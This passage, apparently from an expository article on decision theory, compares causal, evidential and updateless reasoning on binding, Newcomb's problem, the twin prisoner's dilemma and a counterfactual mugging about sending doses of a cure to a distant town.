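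Yudkowsky and Soares point out that binding also distinguishes between cases that look alike. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction, a follower of CDT would bind itself to take one box. It would not bind itself to avoid smoking in the smoking lesion case, because that wouldn't lower its risk of cancer. An agent could even adopt a general rule that whenever someone makes a prediction about it from now on, it will act as it would now choose to bind itself to act. The rule would cover problems the agent hasn't yet thought of.

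But binding can't affect a prediction that somebody has already made. If the predictor studied the agent on Monday and the agent binds itself on Tuesday, a causalist still recommends taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. The agent can never cause her to make a different prediction, so CDT never recommends that it bind itself to take one box. Exact twins who are already in separate rooms when they first learn of their dilemma are in the same position. Other agents may have no way to bind themselves, or may lose more than they gain by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an agent should need any special arrangement when it could act as it would have bound itself to act. They also object that, under CDT, an agent should stop using the theory for future predictions but keep using it for past ones, which some causalists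 accept.

Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather face ruin than give in to blackmail. Two prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own can also cooperate without FDT. In his version of the dilemma, the sentences add up to two years if both stay silent and ten years otherwise, so neither prisoner ever does worse by staying silent. He would build a CDT agent that cared about others, and he thinks situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in a world like ours. Making the agent care about others doesn't help in the distant-town case, where it already cares about everyone equally. A CDT agent would decline the dose only if it had some further aim, such as keeping to a rule for its own sake.

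### What the agent pursues after tails

In a version of the mugging with lives at stake, the agent has one dose of the cure, and a coin toss determines whether a perfect predictor can send ten more to the distant town. After heads, she sends them if and only if she predicts that the agent would have destroyed its dose after tails. After tails, she sends none and asks the agent to destroy its dose. A policy of destroying the dose after tails saves 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5 lives on average, since the agent still treats its own patient after heads. A policy of keeping it saves one life.

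Suppose the coin lands tails, and the agent wants as many people as possible to live. Here a causalist and an evidentialist will agree that destroying the dose defeats this aim. An agent that declines the dose in the original case at least has reason to believe that ten people are alive because the predictor foresaw its choice. After tails, the agent knows that the town has no doses, so if it destroys the dose, its patient dies and nobody benefits.

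An updateless agent will answer that it pursues its aim through its policy. It could have had ten doses sent after heads only if it was an agent that would destroy its dose after tails, and it isn't such an agent if it keeps the dose when the time comes. Similarly, someone might pay for fire insurance at the end of a year without a fire because the insurer covers only people who would pay at that point. The causalist can grant that this was a good arrangement, but she will ask what the agent achieves by destroying the dose once the coin has landed tails, and the answer seems to be nothing.

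The agent could instead say that it cares about what would have happened after heads. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that preferences involving counterfactual outcomes can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for acting as if maximising expected utility, so an agent with such preferences needn't be inconsistent. But if it destroys the dose because of them, it gives up a real patient for people who would have lived if the coin had landed differently, and its aim is no longer just that as many people as possible live.

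In a large universe, those people may be real. Suppose a thousand agents who reason alike face the same arrangement, each with its own coin, patient and town, and half of the coins land heads. If all the agents would destroy their doses after tails, 5,500 people live, compared with 1,000 if they would all keep them. An evidentialist who cares about everyone should destroy its dose even after seeing tails, because its choice is evidence that the predictors elsewhere sent their doses. This is the same reason as in the original distant-town case, and it doesn't require the agent to forget anything. If the arrangement depends on a digit of pi, the digit is the same everywhere, so no town could have received the doses.
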